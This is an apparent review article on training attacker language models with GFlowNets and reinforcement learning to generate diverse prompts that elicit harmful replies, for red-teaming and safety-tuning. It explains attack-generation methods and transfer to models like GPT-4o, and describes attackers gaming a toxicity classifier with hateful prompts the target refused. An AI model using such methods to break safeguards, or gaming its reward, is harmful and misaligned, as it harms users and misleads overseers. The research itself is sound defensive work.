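# Generating diverse attack prompts with GFlowNets to red-team and safety-tune language models

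## Why attackers trained to maximize reward repeat themselves

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it respond harmfully, so that its developers can fix the fault. People can do this by hand, but the work is slow and costly, and a second language model can do much of it. This attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a toxicity classifier scores how likely the answer is to be harmful. The score is the attacker's reward. Training adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring prompts more probable, and the process repeats.

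Attackers trained to maximize reward tend to repeat themselves. Once a prompt works, the attacker keeps writing it with small changes and ignores other good prompts, a problem researchers call mode collapse. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, as the attacker. A GFlowNet is a policy that learns to sample objects with probability proportional to their reward, so a prompt with half the reward of the best one still turns up half as often. How well this addresses mode collapse depends on what causes it, and researchers disagree about that.

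This repetition is a serious problem for defenders, who commonly fix a model by fine-tuning it to refuse the prompts that red-teaming found. If those prompts are a thousand rewordings of one trick, the model learns to refuse only that trick, and a malicious user needs just one other trick that the tests missed.

### The first attackers and their objective

The method goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and Gopher also served as the attacker. They wanted prompts in natural language, which resemble what users might type, and they wanted prompts that differed from one another, so as to catch different faults. Simply asking Gopher for a list of questions yielded half a million of them, of which 3.7 percent drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement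 learning did far better. Its objective, in a simplified version of the form that Lee and colleagues give, is to

maximize E[r(x)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the attacker, x is a prompt it writes, and r(x) is the classifier's probability that the target's answer is toxic. E is the average over the attacker's prompts. The second term penalizes drifting away from p_ref, the reference model, which is the attacker before reward training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the attacker's prompts, so it grows as the attacker produces more text that the reference model would rarely produce. The weight λ sets how strongly drifting is penalized.

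Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep prompts close to natural text. Perez and colleagues added it expressly to stop the attacker from collapsing onto one high-reward prompt, and they tried three strengths. At the weakest, more than 40 percent of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of the questions contained the same word because the attacker kept producing variations of one hypothetical question. At the strongest, the questions were more varied but succeeded less often, and they were about as effective and as varied as those of paid human adversaries.

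### Paying the attacker for novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid that trade-off. They suspected that attackers repeat themselves because maximizing reward pushes them toward a deterministic policy and because nothing in the objective rewards them for trying new prompts. They argued that a heavier drift penalty is a poor remedy because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at red-teaming.

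One way to reduce this repetition is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and novelty rewards, which are higher for prompts that differ more from all those the attacker has already written during training. One novelty reward measures overlap in short runs of words (the SelfBLEU score), and the other measures similarity of meaning using numerical representations of whole sentences. Repeating a prompt lowers its novelty reward, which pushes the attacker to try different ones.

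All their attackers started from the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one task, the attacker added a few words to a truncated film review to make another GPT-2 continue the text in a toxic way. The novelty-seeking attacker succeeded about as often as plain reinforcement learning and wrote much more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it found more effective and more varied prompts. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which had scored a toxicity rate of zero in its developers' own test, it found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes. That count may be too high, because the four examples in the body of the paper are harmless questions, and the replies are muddled, polite non-answers that the classifier rated 51 to 94 percent likely to be toxic.

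Their ablations on the film-review task give more direct evidence about the cause of collapse. No setting of the drift penalty gave both success and variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, increased variety, but much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus on its own slightly increased variety of meaning and had no effect on variety of wording. An attacker can keep choosing at random among the same few prompts, and only a memory of what it has already written pushes it to write different ones.

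Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires someone to tune the weights of the novelty rewards so that they do not outweigh the main one. Their evaluation also makes the method look a little better than it is, because they scored every prompt generated throughout training. An attacker that moved from one narrow habit to the next would look varied overall, even if its prompts were similar at any given moment. Lee and colleagues, who sampled from the finished attacker, got much worse results from the same method.

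### The case against expected reward

Lee and colleagues attribute the repetition to the training objective. Without the drift penalty, expected reward is an average of prompt scores, weighted by the attacker's probability of writing each prompt. It can't exceed the highest score, and it falls below that score whenever the attacker also writes lower-scoring prompts. An attacker that always writes one prompt scoring 0.91 therefore gets a higher expected reward than one that divides its output among ten prompts scoring 0.90. Lee and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning algorithms concentrate probability on the highest-reward actions and often end with a policy that writes a single prompt.

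The argument has a gap, because prompts can tie. If ten prompts all score 0.90, every split among them earns the same, and the objective gives no reason to prefer one prompt to ten. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, fill the gap with an account of how training moves. They study an idealized learner that picks an outcome directly and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Write a for an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the learner's current average. Then for any two outcomes i and j,

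d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Training multiplies each prompt's update by that prompt's probability, which favors prompts that are already common. Suppose two prompts both score 0.9, the attacker's average score is 0.5, and the attacker writes the first prompt 20 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Both have an advantage of 0.4, but the log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate of (0.2 × 0.4) − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.04, only because the first prompt was already more common.

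Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is a little strong for a finite training run. As the attacker stops writing low-reward prompts, its average reward rises, the advantages of the tied prompts shrink toward zero, and probability shifts between them very slowly. The theorem also covers only expected reward, whereas Perez, Hong and Lee all include a drift penalty in the attacker's objective. That penalty changes the problem more than Sinha and colleagues suggest when they say it merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

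### The reply from regularized reinforcement learning

With the penalty included, a line of algebra turns the objective into

−λ · KL(p ‖ p*) + constant, where p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

and Z is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the ideal attacker is p* itself, and p* is a distribution over many prompts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the natural conclusion as a formal corollary: p* gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce, so a regularized generator cannot collapse to a deterministic one.

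*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a GFlowNet the reward p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), which makes its target exactly the p* of penalized reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues also note that, for generating sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness as well as high-reward outputs. The difference between the two methods is therefore not simply that reinforcement learning finds one prompt and GFlowNets sample many. Researchers still disagree about how sharply the target is peaked and whether training ever reaches all of it.

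On the first point the corollary offers little comfort, since a probability can be above zero and still far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs under p*. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

log(p*(x₁)/p*(x₂)) = log(p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂)) + (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/λ

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two prompts whose scores differ by 0.1. An attacker that solved this problem perfectly would be 2.7 times as likely to write the better prompt as the other at λ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, the factor exceeds 10^43, so in practice the attacker would write only the top-scoring prompt. Entropy bonuses have the same defect because they also turn small differences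 in reward into exponential differences in probability.

When the two prompts have equal rewards, the second term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of λ. An unusual attack therefore stays rare even if it works as well as a familiar one. For example, if one twenty-token prompt is half as likely per token as another, it is about a million times less likely overall.

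The target does not have to be narrow. If a classifier gave only 0 or 1, and the reference model's prompts worked 3.7 percent of the time, the rate that Perez and colleagues saw before training, then at λ = 0.1 the ideal attacker would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. Its successful prompts would be exactly as varied as the reference model's successful prompts. The sharp peak comes from small differences in score among prompts that all work, which a defender has little reason to care about. Perez and colleagues enlarged these differences by using a logarithmic transform of the classifier's score as the reward, which keeps climbing as the score approaches 1.

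GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account on a deliberately simple task, rewarding a three-billion-parameter language model equally for writing the number 1 or the number 2. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. They then added a bonus for good answers to which the reference model gives low probability, so that every good answer has the same probability under p*. Many runs now wrote the two numbers in nearly equal proportion, so the shape of the target clearly matters. Most of the collapsed ordinary runs had settled on 1, which the reference model makes more likely, implying that some settled on 2. The shape of the target cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because p* still gave 1 the higher probability. Those runs did not converge to p*, much as one would expect from the rich-get-richer dynamics.

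### Whether training reaches the whole target

Several groups attribute the repetition to how the attacker is trained toward the target distribution. The penalized objective uses the "reverse" KL, the divergence from attacker to target, which penalizes the attacker much more for writing prompts that are unlikely under the target than for leaving out likely ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that training under this measure reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and stops looking for others. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, offer a similar diagnosis. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that the textbook intuition holds for models too simple to fit the target, but that a flexible model trained to the true optimum matches the target under either direction of the divergence. This is correct at the optimum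 but less reassuring for real training runs, which stop early and learn from limited samples.

Standard reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy, meaning that each update uses only what the model currently writes. If an attacker has stopped producing some kind of prompt, no update can bring it back. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that on-policy training can get stuck and stop exploring, and that it cannot simply reuse a replay buffer, a store of earlier prompts and their rewards, because each update makes the stored prompts out of date. The GFlowNet loss accepts prompts from any source that could in principle produce every prompt, so old prompts stay useful. Fresh samples still matter. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model to write summaries, its win rate was 0.82 when 50 percent of the training queries' samples came from the latest batch, and 0.67 when 40 percent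 did.

The code may also fail to optimize the intended objective. Nobody can compute the KL penalty exactly over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines four common ways to use these estimates in training and finds that only one gives an unbiased gradient. In another, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, as if the penalty were absent. The experiments trained models mainly on mathematics, not red-teaming, but an attacker with a miscoded penalty would not be trained toward p*.

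A GFlowNet-style objective does not guarantee variety either. Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL, which adapts GFlowNet ideas to language-model reasoning, on a small grid with four equally good peaks. Both FlowRL and GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of their probability on one peak. Each missed the correct distribution by 0.028, compared with 0.003 for a version of GRPO that divides each reward by how often the outcome occurs. In a four-dimensional grid, the gap was much smaller, 0.00052 against 0.00037. Li and colleagues attribute FlowRL's weakness to the fact that it still minimizes the reverse KL. If they are right, a GFlowNet attacker's success depends heavily on where its training prompts come from. Lee and colleagues draw theirs partly from a replay buffer and partly from the attacker at varying temperatures.

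## How the two-stage training works

Lee and colleagues briefly fine-tune the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 3,003 known attack prompts from two public datasets, so that it can write plausible attacks before any reward training. This model is the initial attacker, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model. In the first stage, they train the attacker as a GFlowNet and store the prompts it writes. In the second stage, the smoothing step, they set that attacker aside and train a new copy of the initial attacker on the successful stored prompts.

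### The reward

The reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp((1/β) · mean of log s(x, y)) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here y is a reply from the target model, and s(x, y) is the toxicity classifier's score for that reply, between 0 and 1. The target's replies vary, so the reward uses the mean score over five of them. The second factor, p_ref(x), is the probability the reference model assigns to the prompt. It favors natural text, because a simple filter can block gibberish prompts. A smaller β gives differences in toxicity more weight, and a smaller γ does the same for naturalness. The main experiments use β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

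Sampling in proportion to R is not the same as sampling in proportion to toxicity. If every reply to a prompt scores s, the toxicity factor is s^(1/β), which at β = 0.1 is the tenth power of the score. Halving the score therefore divides the reward by 1,024. Take three prompts that the reference model considers equally likely, with toxicity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. An ideal attacker would divide its output among them as follows:

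| | Score 0.9 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% | nearly 0 |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | nearly 0 |
| Pure maximizer | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.01, the attacker would write the prompt scoring 0.8 about once in 130,000 attempts.

Because the formula averages logarithms, it strongly favors prompts that work every time. Suppose every reply to one prompt scores 0.9, while another prompt gets four replies scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.001. Their ordinary averages are 0.9 and 0.72, but at β = 0.1 the first prompt's reward is about 800,000 times the second's. The reward is also noisy, because one chance refusal among five replies can change it enormously.

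When γ = 1, the target distribution is the p* of penalized reinforcement learning, where the reward is the log of the toxicity score and the penalty weight λ is β. The GFlowNet differs from penalized reinforcement learning in how it trains toward that distribution.

### The trajectory balance loss

The attacker learns by minimizing, for each prompt it trains on,

L(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

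where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt, and Z is a single number that training adjusts along with the attacker. This loss comes from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. GFlowNets take their name from a picture of water running through pipes. Building an object step by step is like following a path from a source, and the flow that reaches each finished object should equal its reward. Older losses checked the flow at each junction, so news of the final reward traveled back slowly through a long sequence. Trajectory balance checks a whole path at once. The general version has an extra term for objects that the model can build in several ways, but it can write a given text only one way, token by token, so the term disappears.

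If the loss is zero for every possible prompt x, then p(x) = R(x)/Z. The probabilities add up to one, so Z equals the sum of all the rewards, and the attacker samples prompts in exact proportion to their reward. Every reward must be above zero for this to hold, because log R(x) is otherwise undefined.

Trajectory balance can also push the attacker in the opposite direction from expected reward. In the three-prompt example with β = 1 and the equal naturalness factor left out, the correct value of Z is 1.8. If Z already has that value and the attacker writes the prompts 90, 8 and 2 percent of the time, the best prompt appears 1.8 times as often as it should, and the prompt scoring 0.8 appears less than a fifth as often as it should. Trajectory balance then makes the best prompt less common, whereas training on expected reward alone would make it even more common.

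### Learning from old and unusual prompts

Trajectory balance can reuse old prompts, which on-policy training can't simply do, because it sets a condition for each prompt separately. If p(x) is too high or too low for some prompt, the error shows up in the loss whether the prompt came from the current attacker, an earlier version or another program. Whitammer and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss gives the correct distribution for any source of training prompts that can produce every prompt.

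They also proved that when all the training prompts come from the current attacker, minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing a KL divergence, which penalized reinforcement learning already does. Any practical advantage in variety over that method must therefore come largely from training on prompts from other sources.

Lee and colleagues use a batch of 128 prompts in each training step, and for each one the algorithm randomly either reuses a prompt from the replay buffer or samples a new one from the attacker. Half of the new samples use the attacker's normal temperature, and the rest use a random temperature between 0.5 and 2. High temperatures produce unusual prompts, while low ones produce prompts similar to those the attacker already tends to generate. The target answers each new prompt five times, the classifier scores the replies, and the algorithm stores the prompt and its score in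 the buffer. When it later reuses the prompt, it also reuses the score, without running the target again.

Training lasts 5,000 steps. At these settings, the attacker would write about 320,000 fresh prompts and the target about 1.6 million replies. The attacker is guaranteed to sample prompts in proportion to their reward only if the loss is zero on every possible prompt, and training covers a tiny fraction of them.

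### Where the first stage breaks

The first stage alone produces effective and varied attacks against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which have little or no safety training. It does much worse against safety-tuned models. Only 12 percent of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward is too sparse, because the target refuses almost everything and the attacker gets few successes to learn from.

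The reward formula supports the view that the problem is in the search. At β = 0.1, a prompt scoring 0.8 has about a billion times the reward of an equally natural prompt scoring 0.1. The initial attacker already succeeded against Gemma-2b-it a few percent of the time, so this difference in reward should have outweighed the larger number of failing prompts. An attacker that had reached its target distribution would almost never fail, but this one failed 88 percent of the time.

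Toxicity and naturalness are also hard to balance. Lee and colleagues give the example of a 17-word request about credit-card fraud and a 10-word request about disrupting a pharmacy. Both score close to the maximum for toxicity, but log p_ref is −83 for the fraud request and −26 for the pharmacy request. That gap of 57 makes the pharmacy request nearly 10^25 times as likely under the target distribution. At β = 0.1, the pharmacy request would still be as likely as the fraud request if its toxicity score were only 0.003. Length explains part of the gap, because p_ref is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens.

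The target is broader than the comparison suggests because long, unusual prompts vastly outnumber short, common ones, and together they can still make up much of the attacker's ideal output. During training, however, the attacker can easily earn a high reward with short stock phrases. Changing the constants creates other problems. If β is much smaller, the attacker favors odd text that happens to fool the classifier, and if γ is too small, it writes natural but harmless prompts.

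The attacker can fool the classifier even with sensible constants. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat using a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier for the reward. The attacker learned to write prompts requesting ways to hurt groups of people, often groups with invented names. In the four examples they print, the target refuses every time, yet RoBERTa scores the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard, a language model built to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, scores the same exchanges at 0.02 or below. The hateful wording of the prompts probably raised RoBERTa's scores, since the classifier sees the prompt along with the reply.

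Both reinforcement-learning baselines exploited RoBERTa in the same way. Sampling in proportion to reward does not prevent this, because prompts that the classifier wrongly rewards are sampled as often as real attacks with the same reward. Lee and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard for all the safety-tuned targets. Since they used it for both training and evaluation, any of Llama Guard's mistakes that the attacker learned to exploit would count as successful attacks.

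### The smoothing step

The smoothing step takes the prompts that the attacker generated during the first stage and keeps those with a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log p_ref above −100. It then trains a new copy of the initial attacker on these prompts by maximum likelihood, the standard way to train language models to imitate text. This training takes 1,000 steps for the Llama and Gemma targets and uses neither the target nor the classifier.

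The two cutoffs remove the balancing problem. A prompt scoring 0.71 now counts as much as one scoring 0.99, and the gap of 57 between the fraud and pharmacy requests disappears because both pass. A cutoff on naturalness seems to help even without a second stage. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) found 67 distinct successful attacks with such a cutoff, compared with 14 when they multiplied the reward by p_ref.

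Under maximum likelihood, the loss for a stored prompt is −log p(x), which grows without limit as the attacker's probability of writing it approaches zero, so the new attacker also has to cover the whole collection. The collection keeps successful prompts from the entire first stage, including kinds that the attacker later stopped writing. Training restarts from the initial attacker, so the final one does not inherit any tendency to write only a few kinds of prompts that developed by the end of the first stage.

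Against Gemma-2b-it, smoothing raised the toxicity rate from 12 to 85 percent. Lee and colleagues also repeated both stages with β set to 1 and to values from 0.01 to 0.1. With smoothing, the attack prompts stayed both varied and successful at every setting, whereas without it they lost much of one or the other.

The finished attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, so the guarantee behind trajectory balance does not apply to it. The GFlowNet serves to collect good training data. To test whether another method could collect that data, Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with the novelty-seeking attacker of Hong and colleagues, which trains with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, Hong's attacker produced no prompts that passed the cutoffs, while the GFlowNet produced 9,021.

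This comparison shows that the GFlowNet is much better at collecting attack prompts than a method that failed completely. A comparison with plain filtering would be more informative. When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-2 five known attack prompts and asked for another, 8 percent of the results worked on Llama-2-7b-chat. At that rate, 320,000 attempts would yield about 26,000 successes, though many might be near-copies of the examples or fail the cutoffs.

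Smoothing adds little training time. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took about 42 hours and the smoothing step took 2, compared with 103 hours for PPO with novelty rewards and 127 for REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first stage needed about as much GPU memory as the baselines, and the smoothing step needed half as much. Replay probably explains some of the time saved, because about half of each batch requires no new replies. But replay alone could at most halve the time, so other differences between the runs must account for the rest.

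### Many searchers and one buffer

Most of the first stage's time goes into writing prompts, getting replies and scoring them. Because trajectory balance can use prompts from earlier versions of the attacker, other machines can do this work while training continues. In Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony, which Bartoldson and colleagues released in March 2025, several "searchers" each run a slightly outdated copy of the attacker and add scored prompts to a shared buffer. One "trainer" updates the attacker using that buffer. In the red-teaming runs, the searchers deliver their prompts and receive the latest attacker every ten training steps. The trainer draws about half of its data from the newest delivery and the rest from the whole buffer, favoring prompts with high rewards.

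The method also uses a technique from earlier work to avoid learning Z. When the attacker matches its target, log R(x) − log p(x) equals log Z for every prompt, so the average of that difference over a batch is an estimate of log Z. With this estimate, the loss becomes the variance of the difference across the batch, which falls to zero when every prompt has the same ratio of reward to probability. The estimate can be far off early in training, but it improves as the ratios even out.

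Later work suggests that a learned Z can make training unstable. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines FlowRL, which uses a small neural network to predict a separate Z for each question. Replacing the network's output with random noise left average accuracy on mathematics problems about the same, at 36.2 percent against 35.6. In a training log of 421 steps, the gradients exploded 55 times. FlowRL never converged when used to train an attacker for multi-turn conversations, whereas the paper's own method, which estimates Z from the batch, worked. That method also limits extreme updates, which may explain part of its success.

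Lee and colleagues have an easier problem because their attacker needs only one Z and has 5,000 steps to learn it. But even in that setting, Kwon and colleagues found that replacing the single learned Z with a batch average raised the number of distinct successful attacks from 67 to 106.

The red-teaming results of Bartoldson and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point because their runs may still have used a learned Z. They started from Lee and colleagues' training code, and they don't list the batch estimate among their changes. The changes they describe include the asynchronous search, larger replay buffers and a rule that discards the oldest prompts, rather than the lowest-scoring ones, when a buffer fills up. They also left out the smoothing step, so their results should be compared with the first stage alone. In the table, cosine distance measures how much the prompts differ in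 meaning, with 0 for identical prompts. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Attacker and target | Training | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Toxicity rate | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 against GPT-2 | First stage | 1 | 11.9 | 12 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| | Asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| | Asynchronous | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
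| | Asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First stage | 1 | 37.4 | 37 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
| | Asynchronous, smaller buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| | Asynchronous, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 94.8% | 0.37 |

The sevenfold speedup is in elapsed time and comes from using more hardware. The four-GPU run used less total computation than the single-GPU version, but the Llama runs used about a quarter more. Adding searchers beyond four GPUs slowed the GPT-2 runs, which Bartoldson and colleagues attribute mainly to inefficient communication with the buffer.

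For GPT-2, the speedup also reduced variety, with cosine distance falling from 0.65 to 0.42, and even using 64 GPUs recovered only part of the loss. The Llama attackers became slightly more varied and slightly less successful. One of the two Llama runs had a larger buffer and drew less often on the newest prompts, and it gained variety but succeeded less often. The smoothing step might recover more of the variety, since the searchers produce a large store of prompts to filter, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not try it.

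## How varied the attacks are and how well they transfer

Lee and colleagues compared six attackers on five target models. The targets were GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b and three safety-tuned models: Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four attackers learn from a reward: REINFORCE, PPO with novelty rewards, the GFlowNet after its first stage, and the GFlowNet with smoothing. The other two are GPT-2 fine-tuned on known attacks and GPT-2 prompted with five known attacks as examples. Each attacker wrote 10,000 prompts per target. Lee and colleagues plotted the toxicity rate against the average cosine distance between the prompts.

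REINFORCE collapsed to a single prompt. The two attackers without reward training wrote varied prompts that mostly failed. PPO with novelty rewards found effective but not very varied prompts for GPT-2 and Dolly, and did moderately well against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, none of its prompts scored above 0.2 for toxicity, so when it replaced the GFlowNet in the first stage, it produced no effective prompts to smooth on. The prompts in that experiment were far apart, at an average distance of 0.85, but all of them failed. The attacker smoothed on the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 63 percent of the time, at a distance of 0.68.

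Only the smoothed GFlowNet did well on both measures against every target. The first stage alone lost most of its success on the safety-tuned targets. Replacing GPT-2 with a larger attacker, Llama-3.2-1B, raised the toxicity rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 81 to 93 percent. The distance used to measure variety rose only from 0.829 to 0.833, though Lee and colleagues report a significant gain.

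Average distance is a rough measure of variety. It counts failed prompts as well as successful ones, so an attacker could score well because its failed prompts are varied. Lee and colleagues checked for this by grouping prompts by toxicity score, and found that the smoothed attacker's prompts were varied in every group. The average is also a poor guide to the number of different attacks. An attacker that kept repeating ten prompts, each at a distance of 0.9 from the others, would score 0.81, close to the smoothed attacker's 0.83 against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average distance also doesn't show whether the prompts concentrate on a few kinds of harm, a problem that Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found with GFlowNet attackers in *Active Attacks*.

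### Transfer to models the attacker never saw

To test transfer, Lee and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it and tried the prompts on ten other models. The table gives toxicity rates in percent.

| Target | GPT-2 with five examples | REINFORCE | First stage only | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it (used in training) | 18 | 98 | 12 | 85 |
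| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 17 | 0 | 12 | 77 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 25 | 0 | 15 | 68 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 20 | 0 | 11 | 62 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 8 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 8 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 8 | 0 | 5 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 9 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 20 | 0 | 13 | 52 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 25 | 91 | 44 | 67 |
| Starling-7b-beta | 27 | 0 | 21 | 67 |

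PPO with novelty rewards scored zero everywhere, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on known attacks never got above 7 percent.

GPT-2 with five examples was not trained against any target, so its column roughly measures how vulnerable each model is to ordinary attack prompts. The smoothed attacker did 2.5 to 4.4 times as well as this baseline on every unseen model, so much of what it learned from Gemma-2b-it applies to other models. Without smoothing, the GFlowNet did worse than the baseline on nine of the ten unseen models.

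An attacker with only one prompt either succeeds or fails on a new model. REINFORCE's prompt failed on nine models but beat every other attacker on the tenth, Mistral. Lee and colleagues averaged all these figures over five runs, and REINFORCE's success rate on Mistral had a standard deviation of under one percentage point. Five separately trained attackers would probably have settled on different prompts and varied more, so the runs were probably repeated samples from one trained attacker. If so, the averages don't measure how much the results depend on chance in training.

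Lee and colleagues also report two different success rates on Gemma-2b-it for each attacker without reward training. In the main text, the rates are 18.31 percent for GPT-2 with examples and 3.94 percent for the fine-tuned GPT-2. In the appendix, they are 26.71 and 14.99 percent. The transfer rates are the same in both places, and the smoothed attacker is far ahead with either set of figures.

In a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 65 percent of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded, about the same as the attacker's success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat. Lee and colleagues report no baseline for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how many ordinary attack prompts would have worked. Several of the successful Llama-2 prompts they print are fairly mild, such as a request for advice on growing cannabis in a garden, and GPT-4o's developers may not have meant it to refuse all such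 requests.

The stored prompts can also speed up an attack on a new target. Lee and colleagues took the prompts the attacker had written during its first stage against Gemma-2b-it, ran them on the new target and recomputed their toxicity scores. They kept the naturalness scores, which don't depend on the target. They then applied the usual cutoffs and repeated only the smoothing step. On all five new targets (three Gemma and two Llama models), the adapted attacker succeeded more often than the original attacker did by direct transfer.

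This skips the first stage but still requires running the new target. Getting five replies to each of the roughly 320,000 stored prompts would take as many replies as the first stage did, although applying the naturalness cutoff first would reduce the number. The method also can find a weakness of the new target only if the attacker happened to write a suitable prompt while searching for Gemma's weaknesses.

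### Counting distinct attacks

In their ICML 2026 paper on Stable-GFlowNet, Kwon and colleagues measure variety by grouping an attacker's successful prompts by similarity of meaning, with a threshold of 0.7, and counting each group as one distinct attack. The attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the target was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The figures below are averages over three trials of 1,024 prompts.

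| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| Older GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Prompting with examples | 3% | 21 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The older GFlowNet nearly always succeeded, but by repeating itself, with a vocabulary of about 78 words compared with 1,521 for Stable-GFlowNet. Kwon and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-R1, an eight-billion-parameter attacker, without retraining it. Few of its prompts worked, but nearly every success was distinct, whereas Stable-GFlowNet needed about seven successes for each distinct attack. Jailbreak-R1 would therefore find more distinct attacks if it could write more prompts.

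Kwon and colleagues also tested Rainbow Teaming, which rewrites earlier prompts to fill a grid of topics and attack styles. It found 33 distinct attacks. Its reported success rate of 66 percent is probably a mistake, because the appendix lists only 38 successful prompts out of 1,024, or less than 4 percent.

Stable-GFlowNet's lead over the older version doesn't depend on the clustering method. Two other algorithms found 81 and 88 clusters among its successful prompts, compared with 18 and 15 among the older GFlowNet's. The lead also held when a different classifier judged the attacks. Kwon and colleagues trained the attacker with Llama Guard 3, but when Google's ShieldGemma scored the results, 94 percent of the prompts still succeeded, with 107 distinct attacks, so most of the successes were not just quirks of the classifier used in training.

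However, the older GFlowNet in this comparison seems to be only the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method. Kwon and colleagues describe it as trajectory balance with a replay buffer and mention no smoothing step. They also trained for several hundred steps of about 96 prompts each, whereas Lee and colleagues used 5,000 steps of 128. The sevenfold gain that Kwon and colleagues report is therefore over a briefly trained first stage, and nobody has compared Stable-GFlowNet with the full two-stage method.

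### Where the gain comes from

Kwon and colleagues mainly blame the older method's instability on having to learn Z. Their loss avoids Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))²

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should generate it twice as often, whatever Z is. Training applies this loss to every pair of prompts in a batch.

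The result is almost the same as the simpler method of estimating log Z from a batch average. Let dᵢ = log p(xᵢ) − log R(xᵢ) for each prompt in a batch of N. The loss for a pair is then (dᵢ − dⱼ)², which expands to dᵢ² + dⱼ² − 2dᵢdⱼ. Averaged over all N² pairs, each squared term becomes the mean of d², and dᵢdⱼ becomes the square of the mean, so

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − dⱼ)² = 2 · (mean of d² − (mean of d)²) = 2 · Var(d)

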